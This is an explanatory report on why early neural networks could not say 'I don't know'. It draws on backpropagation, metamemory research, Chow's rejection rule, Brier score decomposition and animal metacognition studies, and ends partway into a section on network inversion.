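# Early neural networks and the ability to say "I don't know"

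## What were early neural networks, and what is knowledge about one's own knowledge?

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple processing units, joined by connections of adjustable strength, that learns a task from examples. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers trained such networks to read handwriting, recognise speech and form the past tenses of English verbs, and some became good at these tasks. How well a system does a task is its object-level competence. Metaknowledge is a system's knowledge of what it knows, what it does not know and what it is likely to get wrong. A person who answers a question with "I don't know" is showing metaknowledge. The networks of the period could be highly competent and have no metaknowledge. Understanding how this was possible requires a rough idea of how the networks worked and of what psychologists of the same years had learned about metaknowledge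 in people.

### Units, weights and training

In this report, "early neural networks" means those of the field's revival, from roughly 1982 to the late 1990s. Researchers who worked on them called their approach connectionism, or parallel distributed processing. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, instead uses "early" for the machines of the 1950s and 1960s, and describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened some twenty years later.

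Such a network is trained on examples rather than programmed to do its task. Olazaran explains that the trainer collects a representative sample of inputs with their correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network's output is wrong.

A small network for reading handwritten digits might have 256 input units, one for the darkness of each pixel in a 16 by 16 image, followed by 30 hidden units and 10 output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to every output unit. Each of these 7,980 connections has a weight. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a constant that makes it easier or harder to switch on, so the network has 8,020 adjustable numbers in total.

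A hidden unit multiplies each pixel's value by the weight on its connection to that pixel, then adds up the products and its bias. It converts the sum x into an activity between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A sum of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. The output units do the same with the activities of the 30 hidden units, and the digit whose output unit has the highest activity is taken as the answer. The middle units are called "hidden" because they are neither pixels nor answers, and the trainer never specifies what they should respond to.

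The weights start out as small random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless. The usual way to improve the weights was back-propagation of error, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made widely known in 1986. If the image is a 3, the target is an activity of 1 for the "3" unit and 0 for the other nine. A half-trained network might produce 0.6 for "3" and 0.7 for "8", misreading the image as an 8. The algorithm measures the total error as half the sum of the squared differences between targets and outputs. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the total error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

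For an output unit the calculation starts from an error signal:

(target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The signal for the "3" unit is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, and the signal for the "8" unit is −0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.147. Each weight from a hidden unit to an output unit changes by the output unit's signal, times the hidden unit's activity, times a constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a hidden unit whose activity is 0.9, the weight from that hidden unit to "3" rises by about 0.043, and its weight to "8" falls by about 0.066.

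Hidden units are harder to correct because they have no target. Back-propagation solves this by passing the error signals backwards along the same connections. If our hidden unit had a weight of 0.5 to "3" and 1.2 to "8", its share of the error (leaving the other eight digits aside) is 0.096 × 0.5 − 0.147 × 1.2, or about −0.128. Multiplying by the unit's own 0.9 × 0.1 gives a signal of about −0.012. The negative sign means the unit was too active for a 3, so the weights from the inked pixels that had switched it on all drop a little. The trainer repeats the procedure many times over thousands of images, until the errors are few.

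After training, the weights stay fixed. The activities of the units change with every image, so the 8,020 numbers are all that remains of the training. This is what connectionists meant when they said that the knowledge is in the weights. They were also drawing a contrast with the dominant approach to artificial intelligence, which built programs out of explicit symbolic structures and rules for manipulating them. A symbolic digit reader might contain a line stating that an 8 has two closed loops, one above the other. A programmer can find that line, read it and delete it, and another part of the program can check whether it exists. In the trained network, no number or group of numbers is a separate entry for 8, and most of the weights serve several digits at once. This arrangement has advantages, such as a tolerance for handwriting that no one anticipated, but it leaves no list to consult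 to find out what the network has learned.

### An object level and a meta-level

While connectionists were building these networks, psychologists were working out how people keep track of their own memories. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) set out the framework that organised much of this research, which rests on three principles. First, mental processes divide into at least two levels, an object level that does the remembering and a meta-level above it. Second, the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Third, information flows between the levels in both directions. In monitoring, information passes up from the object level and updates the model. In control, information passes down and starts, continues or stops something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

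Suppose a student is revising capital cities for an exam. Before she opens the book, she decides how well she needs to know each capital, which Nelson and Narens call the norm of study. If the exam is a month away, she must set the norm higher to allow for forgetting. She then looks down the list and judges which capitals will be hard to learn. After a first pass, she covers the answers and tests herself. She recalls Helsinki for Finland and estimates whether she will still recall it in the exam (a judgement of learning). She can't recall Australia's capital, so she estimates whether she knows it anyway and would recognise it if she saw it (a feeling of knowing). Making these judgements is called monitoring, and using them to decide how to study is called control. She spends more time on any capital whose estimate falls short of her norm, perhaps with a different technique, and moves on from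 the rest.

Monitoring and control have to be separate because control by itself yields no information. A student who decides to spend longer on Australia does not learn from that decision whether the extra time worked. The meta-level also has a model of the object level, but not the reverse.

The framework does not require the model to be right. In one experiment, Nelson and Narens told college students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall all of them on the coming test. The students then recalled 49%. They had monitored their learning badly and so stopped studying too soon. This is why Nelson and Narens treat what people report about their own minds as data to explain, much as an optician studies a telescope's distortions without trusting the view through it.

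In these terms, the trained digit reader has only an object level. Back-propagation resembles monitoring and control because it reads the outputs and changes the weights, but it needs the trainer to supply the correct answer for every image, and it stops when training ends. The student has to judge whether she knows the capital of Australia without seeing the correct answer.

### The feeling of knowing

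*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports the first experiments on how accurate such judgements are. Hart tested whether people who fail to recall something can tell whether it is in their memory. Participants first tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions, where the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Recognition is generally easier than recall, so the test can distinguish answers that participants had stored but could not recall from answers they had not stored.

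Hart ran the experiment with 22 people and again with 16. Both times, the feeling of knowing was a relatively accurate indicator of what was in memory, and people's predictions partly separated their later successes from their later failures. This was puzzling at the time because it was unclear what people could be inspecting to judge that an answer was in memory when they couldn't retrieve it.

Dozens of studies used Hart's method afterwards, and the standard result was accuracy reliably above chance and far from perfect. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, give a typical figure. They put questions to 32 undergraduates until each had missed 21, had them rank the missed questions by how likely they were to recognise the answer, and gave a test with four alternatives on some of them. The students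 chose correctly 49% of the time, where blind guessing would give 25%. To score the rankings the authors used a correlation called gamma. Take all pairs made of one question the student later got right and one he or she got wrong; gamma is the share of pairs that the student had ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, ties excluded. Perfect insight gives 1 and none gives 0. The average was 0.29, which corresponds to about 65 pairs in the right order for every 35 in the wrong one. (Gamma measures discrimination, whether confidence is higher where the person is right; it is silent on calibration, whether the stated level of confidence matches the rate of success.)

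Some of the shortfall comes from the test, because a lucky guess on an unknown item counts against the person's judgement, but some of it is real. In Nelson and Narens's first memory-monitoring experiments, which used freshly studied pairs of numbers and words, people's judgements were very consistent but barely predicted what they would recognise. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, which shows a reliable but false image. The judgements' accuracy turned out to depend on how well people had learned the material. Four weeks after study, gamma was 0.00 for items participants had recalled correctly once during learning, and 0.41 for items they had recalled four times.

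Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued that the feeling of knowing is a by-product of trying to retrieve an answer, not a direct look at what is stored in memory. On his account, when fragments come to mind easily, people feel that they know, whether or not the fragments are correct. The feeling should therefore mislead people on questions that readily bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this by sorting questions according to how readily they bring answers to mind and how often those answers are right. The feeling grew stronger with the number of answers a question called up, independently of whether people later recognised the correct one. For example, someone who thinks of Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia has a strong feeling of knowing, even though the capital is Canberra.

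People seem to have some information about their own memories that others lack. Nelson and Narens report experiments in which one person tried to answer questions, a second watched, and a third saw only the questions. All three then predicted which of the missed answers the first person would recognise. The first person predicted significantly better than the third, and the observer fell in between. In another comparison, however, people's own feelings predicted their recognition less well (a gamma of 0.28) than statistics on how many people in general could recall each answer (0.38). This makes people a modest standard for judging machines, since they infer what they know from clues, with results better than chance but sometimes worse than a table of averages.

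### Deciding quickly that one does not know

Hart's participants were judging that they did know something. The opposite judgement is more striking to compare with a network because people can make it very quickly. Most people asked what Napoleon ate on his ninth birthday do not search their memories for long. If people said "I don't know" only after a complete and unsuccessful search, it should take them longer than finding an answer does. The other finding that drew Nelson and Narens to the subject was that people asked whether they could recall particular items gave valid "no" answers in less time than a search of memory would have taken.

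Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), which *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) cites as one of the earliest studies of the topic, proposed a two-stage explanation of how people decide that they don't know something. A person who hears a question first searches for anything that might be relevant, and rapidly answers "don't know" if nothing turns up. If something does turn up, the person examines it in detail and gives a slow "don't know" only if it fails to settle the question. A question about Napoleon's birthday meal gets the rapid answer. A question about whether Helsinki has more bridges than Oslo may well get the slow one, since a person who has visited either city has relevant memories to examine first.

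*Knowing that you don't know* later extended the work to stories in six experiments. Some questions were about things the story never mentioned, and others were about things the story explicitly described as unknown. In certain conditions, readers answered "don't know" faster when the story had provided no information, even though a reader who has just been told that something is unknown would seem to have that answer ready. This follows from the two-stage account, because a stored statement, even a statement of ignorance, is relevant material, and examining it takes time.

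Slow "don't knows" also depend on monitoring. Nelson and colleagues found that the stronger people's feeling of knowing, the longer they searched before giving up without an answer. The feeling thus helps determine how much effort people put into a question.

People are not always quick to say "I don't know". In problem-solving data that Ackerman reanalysed, 44 people who had used both options took an average of 44.2 seconds to respond "I don't know" and 25.6 seconds to submit a solution. Quick "I don't know" responses seem to occur mainly with questions of fact, where a first check of memory can find nothing, whereas a puzzle always gives people something to work on. People also say "I don't know" less often than they should. On a set of misleading maths and logic problems, they chose it for only 7% of their responses, although their success rate was about 35%. Ackerman's own three experiments,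 with 596 participants, nevertheless support the view that giving up is a decision in its own right. How often people opted out varied with the task and the individual, but the level of confidence at which they did so stayed much the same across tasks, incentives and the wording of the option.

People also treat their own lack of knowledge as evidence. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He had no memory of doing so and was certain he never had, because, he said, it was not something one would forget. They then gave 14 undergraduates short scenarios and had them rate how likely it was that a character had had some experience, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). The average rating was 1.26 when the scenario didn't mention memory and −0.78 when the character could not remember the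 experience. Among characters who could not remember, the average was −1.46 for experts on the subject and −0.10 for novices. This difference makes sense because an expert on birds who does not remember seeing a robin has probably never seen one, while a five-year-old may have forgotten.

These students were judging fictional people, so the results are indirect evidence of how people treat their own memories. Finding nothing in memory means "no" if a person knows the field well and "I don't know" otherwise. To tell which applies, the person must estimate how much they know about the field as a whole. Gentner and Collins suspected that people make this estimate by noticing how many similar facts come to mind as they search their memory. Their second experiment ruled that out but did not establish how people make the estimate.

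## How does being unable to say "I don't know" differ from answering poorly?

A system answers poorly if many of its answers are wrong. It is unable to say "I don't know" if it answers questions it will get wrong the same way as questions it will get right. Either fault can occur without the other. A quiz that penalises wrong answers can measure how much each fault lowers the score.

### Three systems take a quiz

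Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4 points and silence earns 0. Each question has many possible answers. If p is the probability that a system's answer is right, the average return on answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so a system should answer when it is more than 80% likely to be right and otherwise stay silent.

System A is right 70% of the time but has no signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Its p is therefore 0.7 on every question, and answering them all scores an average of 5 × 0.7 − 4 = −0.5 points per question. Refusing half the questions at random would halve the loss, but the remaining answers would be no more accurate. A's best policy is to refuse every question and score 0.

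System B is also right 70% of the time, but it has a signal that accurately separates the questions it is strong on from those it is weak on. It is 98% reliable on the strong group, which makes up 65% of the questions, and 18% reliable on the weak group, which makes up the other 35%. Answering a strong-group question earns 0.9 points on average, and answering a weak-group question loses 3.1. B answers only the strong group, so it averages 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585 points per question across both groups.

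System C is worse at the task than A or B. It gets 98% of one half of the questions right and 22% of the other half, or 60% overall. But it can tell which half a question belongs to, so it answers only those in the first half and scores 0.45.

| System | Accuracy when answering everything | Points per question when answering everything | Points per question under its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
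| A | 70% | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 70% | −0.5 | 0.585 |
| C | 60% | −1.0 | 0.45 |

If A kept answering everything, it would need 89% accuracy to earn as much as C and about 92% to earn as much as B.

Whether C outscores A depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, every system should answer every question, and A and B score 0.7 while C scores 0.6. C overtakes A once the penalty exceeds about 0.72 points. The percentage of right answers includes no penalty for errors, so it ranks A level with B and ahead of C.

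### Chow's rejection rule

The 80% threshold is a case of a general rule developed for reading machines, which have to read some characters spoiled by worn type and electrical noise. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory, where the designer assigns a penalty to each outcome in advance and looks for the system with the lowest expected penalty. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for refusing to answer, which engineers call rejection, and how errors and rejections trade off under it.

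The rule follows from three costs. Let a right answer cost R, a wrong answer cost W and a rejection cost S. If all errors are equally bad, the best answer to give is the most probable one. Call its probability p. Answering then costs pR + (1 − p)W on average, and rejecting costs S. Rejecting is cheaper when

p < (W − S) / (W − R)

In the quiz, R is −1 (a gain), W is 4 and S is 0, which gives a threshold of 4/5. Engineers usually set R to 0 and W to 1, so the threshold becomes 1 − S. On that scale, the quiz has a rejection cost of 0.2. A machine can follow the rule without knowing p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) proves that, for a rejection cost below 0.5, it is enough to know whether each possible answer's probability exceeds the threshold.

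Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone. If B's threshold rises slowly from 0, B rejects nothing until the threshold passes 0.18, when it rejects the weak 35% of the questions. It would have got 82% of these wrong, so its errors fall by 0.35 × 0.82 = 0.287 of all questions. When the threshold passes 0.98, B rejects the remaining 65% as well, which removes another 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.013. Together these make 0.30, which is B's error rate when it answers everything. The calculation doesn't require marking any answers, but it works only if the probabilities are correct.

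Chow's proof that the rule is optimal makes the same assumption. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, pointed out that real classifiers only estimate these probabilities. If a classifier overestimates them for potatoes and underestimates them for carrots, a single threshold accepts too many doubtful potato classifications and rejects too many reliable carrot ones. They gave each class its own threshold and tested this on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near the English village of Feltwell, with classifiers that included a neural network with 15 hidden units. At rejection rates of up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy.

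It can be hard to set the costs, such as how many minutes of a doctor's time a wrong diagnosis is worth. A designer might instead fix the highest acceptable error rate among the answers and maximise the number of questions answered, or fix the share of questions to answer and minimise the errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs: estimate the expected loss from answering each question, and reject those where it is above a threshold. This kind of rule is also optimal for a classifier whose answers are not the best possible, provided the expected loss is that of the answers it actually gives. To apply the rule, a system needs a score that ranks questions correctly from safest to riskiest, and someone has to choose the threshold.

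### Calibration and discrimination

A system can state accurate probabilities and still have no such order. Suppose A attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same on right and wrong answers. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses the term "base rate judge" for a forecaster like this, who always reports the overall frequency of an event. An example is a weather forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day of the year.

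The Brier score, devised for weather forecasts in 1950, measures both properties together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For A it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If B gives 98% on its strong group and 18% on its weak group, its score is 0.064. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out how the meteorologist Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973:

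Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both A and B. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration. It is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence, and it is 0 for both systems. Resolution measures discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the success rate at each level of confidence and the overall success rate. A uses only one level, so its resolution is 0. B's is

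0.65 × (0.98 − 0.70)² + 0.35 × (0.18 − 0.70)² = 0.146

This accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. C's Brier score is also much better than A's, although C is less accurate. C has an uncertainty of 0.24 and a resolution of 0.144, which gives a score of 0.096.

Suppose B becomes overconfident and gives 99% on its strong group and 90% on its weak one. Its resolution doesn't change, but its reliability term rises to 0.182 and its Brier score to 0.246, which is worse than A's. If it applies the 80% threshold to these probabilities, it answers everything and loses 0.5 points a question. But it still gives its strong group the higher probability, so someone who checks its record can restore the full 0.585 by raising the threshold to 95%. Siegert describes a more general repair, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed at that level. This would turn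 B's 99% back into 98% and its 90% into 18%. It wouldn't help A, whose 70% would stay at 70%.

This is why rejection depends mainly on discrimination. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that a confidence score often only has to rank examples accurately. It also describes the usual way to display the result, which is to plot accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. A's curve is flat at 70%, while B's rises from 70% with no rejections to 83% when it rejects the riskiest fifth of its questions and 98% when it rejects the riskiest 35%.

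B would score 0.99 on gamma, the measure used for feelings of knowing. That is far above the average for the students Nelson and colleagues tested, so B is an ideal case. People fall somewhere between A and B.

### Four abilities behind one phrase

A person who says "I don't know" may be using at least four abilities, and a machine can have some of them without the others.

The simplest part of being able to say "I don't know" is having a refusal among one's possible responses. The digit reader has ten output units, and none of them is a refusal. An engineer can add an eleventh for that purpose, but adding it does not determine when the digit reader should use it. In the quiz, contestant A can stay silent, but only on every question or at random. People can also decline to answer, but they don't always use that option well, as Ackerman's participants showed on misleading problems.

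B differs from A in that its confidence tracks its success. This does not require the ability to refuse, since B's confidence could still be measured in a quiz that forced it to answer every question. The digit readers of the period that rejected doubtful images combined the ability to refuse with a confidence signal of this kind, though the signal's quality varied.

Noticing novel inputs is a separate ability, because past success is weak evidence of how a system will do on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose B's signal places some unfamiliar questions in the strong group, but B gets only 10% of them right. Each one it answers loses 3.5 points on average. If one question in seven is unfamiliar, these losses cancel everything B gains on the rest. B's calibration and discrimination on the original questions would be unchanged, so testing it on only those questions would not reveal the problem.

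Hendrickx and colleagues separate "ambiguity rejection", for inputs on which a model can't reliably choose among the answers, from "novelty rejection", for inputs too unlike its training examples. Ambiguity rejection requires the probability of each answer given the input, while novelty rejection requires an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training. A standard multilayer network learns only the answer probabilities, so on its own it supports only ambiguity rejection. A filter that compares each input with the training examples can catch a musical note sent to a digit reader, but without access to the reader's answers it cannot detect that the reader confuses 3s with 8s.

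The most demanding ability is representing one's own knowledge in a form that other processes can use. B's signal might be connected only to its refusal, while the student revising capital cities can use her estimates both to plan her revision and to tell a friend which countries to test her on. Cortese (2021), in *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning*, reviews evidence and proposals about the role of confidence in learning. Confidence may determine how much evidence to gather before a decision, how far to revise a belief after a surprise, when to explore and when to abandon a strategy. Some of these effects are better established than others, and Cortese describes the link between confidence and changes of strategy as speculative.

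People can also tell one another how confident they are, and *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* uses this ability to distinguish two systems. The first works implicitly, controls processes within a single individual and exists in many animals. The second explicitly represents properties of one's thinking so that several people can coordinate, and is probably unique to humans.

### What an animal's refusal proves

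Psychologists have argued for decades over how much a refusal reveals, because animals can refuse a question but cannot explain why. *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (Comstock, 2019) describes a typical experiment. An animal sees a screen of lit pixels and presses one key if the pixels are dense and another if they are sparse. A correct response earns food, an error brings a time-out, and a third key skips the trial. Animals, like people, tend to skip the screens near the boundary between dense and sparse. *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2004) surveyed work of this kind on humans, monkeys and a dolphin. The paper drew 21 commentaries, and *Unsure Minds*, in Science News, reported that opinions in them varied widely.

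The sceptics argue that the animal has learned a third category. It is wrong about half the time on screens of middling density, so pressing the skip key brings more reward on average than pressing either of the others. Reward alone could teach it to skip those screens, just as reward taught it the keys for dense and sparse ones, without the animal judging what it knows. Comstock describes another version, in which the animal hesitates over a difficult screen and learns to press the skip key whenever its arm is slow to move. It would then be responding to its body rather than to its memory. Comstock accepts such explanations for the early experiments, which involved weeks of training with immediate rewards, but not for later ones designed to rule them out.

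Memory tests allow a stricter comparison. Crystal (2019) explains the reasoning behind a 2001 experiment by Hampton, in which monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. On some trials they could decline the test for a less attractive reward, and on others they had to take it. If an animal can tell whether it has a memory, it should do better on tests it chooses than on tests it has to take. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses correctly one time in four. On forced tests it will be right 62.5% of the time. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on every test it takes, but if it declines half the tests just because the delay was long, it will stay at 62.5%. The comparison has to be between tests with the same delay, because a monkey that avoided all long delays would also do better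 on the tests it chose.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that rhesus monkeys avoided tests when their memory was poor and performed accurately on those they took. In later experiments, they tended to decline tests after longer delays and when the experimenters had given them no picture to remember. In another study, *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to remember the order of pictures in a list. They declined more often when the two test pictures had been close together in the list, which made the order harder to remember, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. The test screen didn't show how far apart the pictures had been in the list, so whatever guided the monkeys' choices had to come from memory.

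An animal's confidence can also track its success when it has no way to refuse to answer. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys pick a picture they had seen earlier from a set of nine, then bet on their choice by selecting one of two icons. The risky icon brought a large reward if they were right and nothing if they were wrong, while the other always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct choices than after errors. Researchers later built networks that place similar bets.

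Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, say that explanations based on learned associations dominated the field for a long time, and they question that approach. Smith and Beran similarly argue that such explanations account poorly for some important results. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the animals are thinking about their own thoughts. Carruthers, as summarised in *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, accepts that an animal may be using an internal cue but denies that this amounts to thought about thought. A weak memory could trigger the decline response directly, as an empty stomach triggers a search for food, without the animal representing its memory as weak. The same paper describes an artificial neural network, produced by simulated evolution, that memorises a pattern and can decline a test on it.

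Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand*, argue that research on animals had not sufficiently separated monitoring from control. How often an animal declines depends on how well it monitors its memory and how willing it is to risk an error. A cautious animal with poor monitoring and a bold one with good monitoring could decline equally often, so a refusal alone does not show that an animal's confidence tracks its success. Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests helps separate the two factors, because caution alone does not make the chosen answers more accurate. The best of these experiments therefore give good evidence that the animals' confidence tracks their success, but they do not show that the animals represent their own knowledge in a form available for other uses.

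### Is metaknowledge only more competence?

A sceptic could reply that B simply knows more than A, because it has learned which questions are hard, which is just another fact about them. On this view, A has no separate deficit, and more training would remove the difference between A and B along with their errors.

This is correct in some cases. If a system makes no errors and its inputs never change, refusing can't improve its score. The system does not even have to be perfect. One that is 95% reliable on half its questions and 85% reliable on the other half should answer all of them in the quiz, so being able to tell the halves apart earns it nothing. On true-or-false questions, knowledge of one's errors can even turn into competence directly. If B knew that it was right only 18% of the time on some group of true-or-false questions, it could reverse its answers there and be right 82% of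 the time. (The quiz allows many possible answers in order to block this.)

The sceptic is also right about an ideal classifier, which has the exact probability of every answer. It can apply Chow's rule without any information about itself, because its only errors are those that the task makes unavoidable. Real classifiers also make errors because of what they have failed to learn. The capital of Australia is unambiguous, yet a student may be unreliable on it. Her teacher could learn this from her past tests without knowing the capital either. Franc and colleagues use similar evidence. They take examples of a classifier's answers and train a score to predict its losses, without access to its inner workings. The score depends on the classifier as well as the task, so it would have to change if someone replaced the classifier with one that made different mistakes.

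Biological evidence also supports the separation. *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites experiments on rodents and monkeys in which researchers inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex and changed how well the animals' confidence tracked their success, independently of their performance on the task. If metaknowledge were just high competence, the two should have changed together. The finding suggests some second-order computation, though the paper adds that this computation may be automatic and learned from reward.

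Hendrickx and colleagues describe two situations in which more training examples do not make a model more accurate. In one, the input does not determine the answer. Suppose 60% of the people who draw a certain stroke mean a 1 and 40% mean a 7. The best possible reader answers "1" and is wrong 40% of the time. More examples will improve its estimate of the 60% but not its answer, and in the quiz it would lose 1 point each time it answered. This is ambiguity in the strict sense, uncertainty that remains however much a system has learned, unlike ignorance, which comes from not having learned. Fumera and colleagues point out that rejection can bring the error rate below the lowest rate possible for a classifier that always answers.

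In the other situation, the right answer can be learned, but not by this kind of model. A network without hidden units can only divide its inputs with straight boundaries, so it will keep making errors where the true boundary is curved, however many examples it is trained on. A more flexible model might learn the boundary, but it usually needs more data and is more likely to fit chance patterns in its training data.

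Changing inputs can cause errors even in a model that made none on its training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes of such change: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, people construct inputs to mislead the model, and the population the inputs come from may drift. Retraining can correct the resulting errors once someone has collected and labelled the new inputs. Until then, the model can use only what it has already learned, and unless it can detect that the inputs are new, it processes them in the same way as familiar ones.

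## Why did a trained network answer every question put to it?

A network trained to read digits returns a digit even when its input is a musical note, a blank page, or a photograph of a cow scanned and reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. This behaviour follows from how a network computes, what its output units stand for, and what training rewards and leaves in the network, although nobody designed the networks of the period to behave this way.

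### A formula with a value for every image

The trained digit reader is a fixed formula. It multiplies, adds and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), until it has ten numbers. None of these steps can fail. A blank page sets every pixel to 0, so each hidden unit receives only its bias, and the same calculation then produces ten numbers, as it does for a neat 3. Even if every pixel were pure black or pure white, there would be about 10^77 possible images. The formula gives a result for all of them, although training used only a few thousand.

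One of the ten numbers is practically always the highest, so the rule of answering with the highest always yields a digit. A musical note might leave all ten output units almost inactive, and an engineer who looked at the activities could take that as a warning, but the rule depends only on which number is highest. The answer is "4" whether the unit for 4 leads by 0.98 to 0.01 or by 0.06 to 0.05.

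### Training with no correct refusals

Adding an eleventh output unit for "not a digit" does not help if the training images stay the same. All of them are digits, so the new unit's target is 0 every time. Its activity starts at about 0.5, which gives an error signal of −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. The signal stays negative because the activity is always above the target, so each step lowers the unit's bias and all of its incoming weights.

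After enough steps, nearly all of these weights are negative. Hidden activities are never below 0, so the hidden layer can only push the unit down. If the unit's bias has reached −2, its activity cannot exceed about 0.12 for any image. The network has learned never to refuse, which is correct on this training set.

In the quiz, not answering was sometimes the best response. The error measure in back-propagation doesn't include that option, because every target is a digit. In Chow's terms, nobody has set a cost of rejection. A trainer can change this by adding images that are not digits, as some engineers of the period did, but must then decide which of the countless possible images to include.

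### No record of the examples

Ten thousand training images of 256 pixels each contain 2.56 million numbers, and the network trained to read them keeps 8,020. Much of a network's usefulness comes from this compression, since a network that merely stored its examples could not read new handwriting. But the compression also removes the information about which inputs the network was trained on.

A single logistic unit can illustrate this. Suppose it separates handwritten 7s from 1s by the bar at the top of the digit, with x = −1 for no bar and x = 1 for a bar of normal length. In the training set, 88% of the digits with a normal bar are 7s, and 88% of those without one are 1s. Training settles on a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, because 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. The unit is then well calibrated on digits like those in the training set.

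Suppose the next figure has x = 5. Its bar is three times the normal length and may really be a ruled line on the form. No training figure looked like this, yet the unit gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−10)) = 0.99995 of being a 7. The odds in favour of a 7 were about 7 to 1 and are now about 22,000 to 1. The sum inside the formula grows in proportion to x, and no term reduces it when a figure is unlike those seen in training.

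Suppose instead that the trainer had also included a thousand figures with x = 5, all of them 7s. The unit's output for them would already have been so close to 1 that their error signals would have been almost 0, and the weight would have stayed at 2.00. The weight is therefore the same whether the unit was trained on a thousand such figures or none, and nothing else in the program records the difference unless the program kept the examples.

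### Saturated hidden units

Hidden layers change what happens far from the data, because a hidden unit's activity always stays between 0 and 1. As an input moves away from the training examples in a fixed direction, the sum in nearly every hidden unit grows in size, and the unit's activity approaches one of those limits. Engineers call such a layer saturated. Once the layer is saturated, the output units receive the same activities however much further the input moves.

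An output unit for "3" might have a bias of −2 and weights of 4, 3 and −5 from three hidden units. An ambiguous image near the training data might give hidden activities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is then 0.6 and the output is 0.65, which suggests some doubt. Far from the training data in one direction, the activities become 1, 1 and 0, so the sum is 5 and the output is 0.993. In another direction they become 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 0.0009.

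The output therefore levels off, whereas the single unit's keeps climbing towards 1. Thirty hidden units have about a billion combinations of fully on and fully off, and the training examples constrain the output for very few of them. Some plateaus will be near 0.5 by chance, but nothing in the calculation moves the others there. Weights large enough to separate the digits sharply tend to produce sums well away from 0, and so outputs well away from 0.5.

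The cause is partly geometrical, because a logistic hidden unit divides the possible inputs with a flat boundary and stays on for everything on one side, however far away. Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset (1995), in *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks*, called the standard multilayer network inherently unreliable at rejecting patterns from outside its training classes. One of the designs they compared with it used hidden units that respond most strongly to a limited range of weighted input sums and turn off above and below it.

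### Running a network backwards

Experimenters could use the network itself to find strange inputs. Back-propagation can carry error signals one layer further back than training requires, to the pixels. The experimenter freezes the weights, picks an answer such as "3" and starts from any image. The error signals show which pixels to darken and which to lighten to bring the outputs closer to those for a clear 3. The experimenter adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. Researchers called this network inversion.

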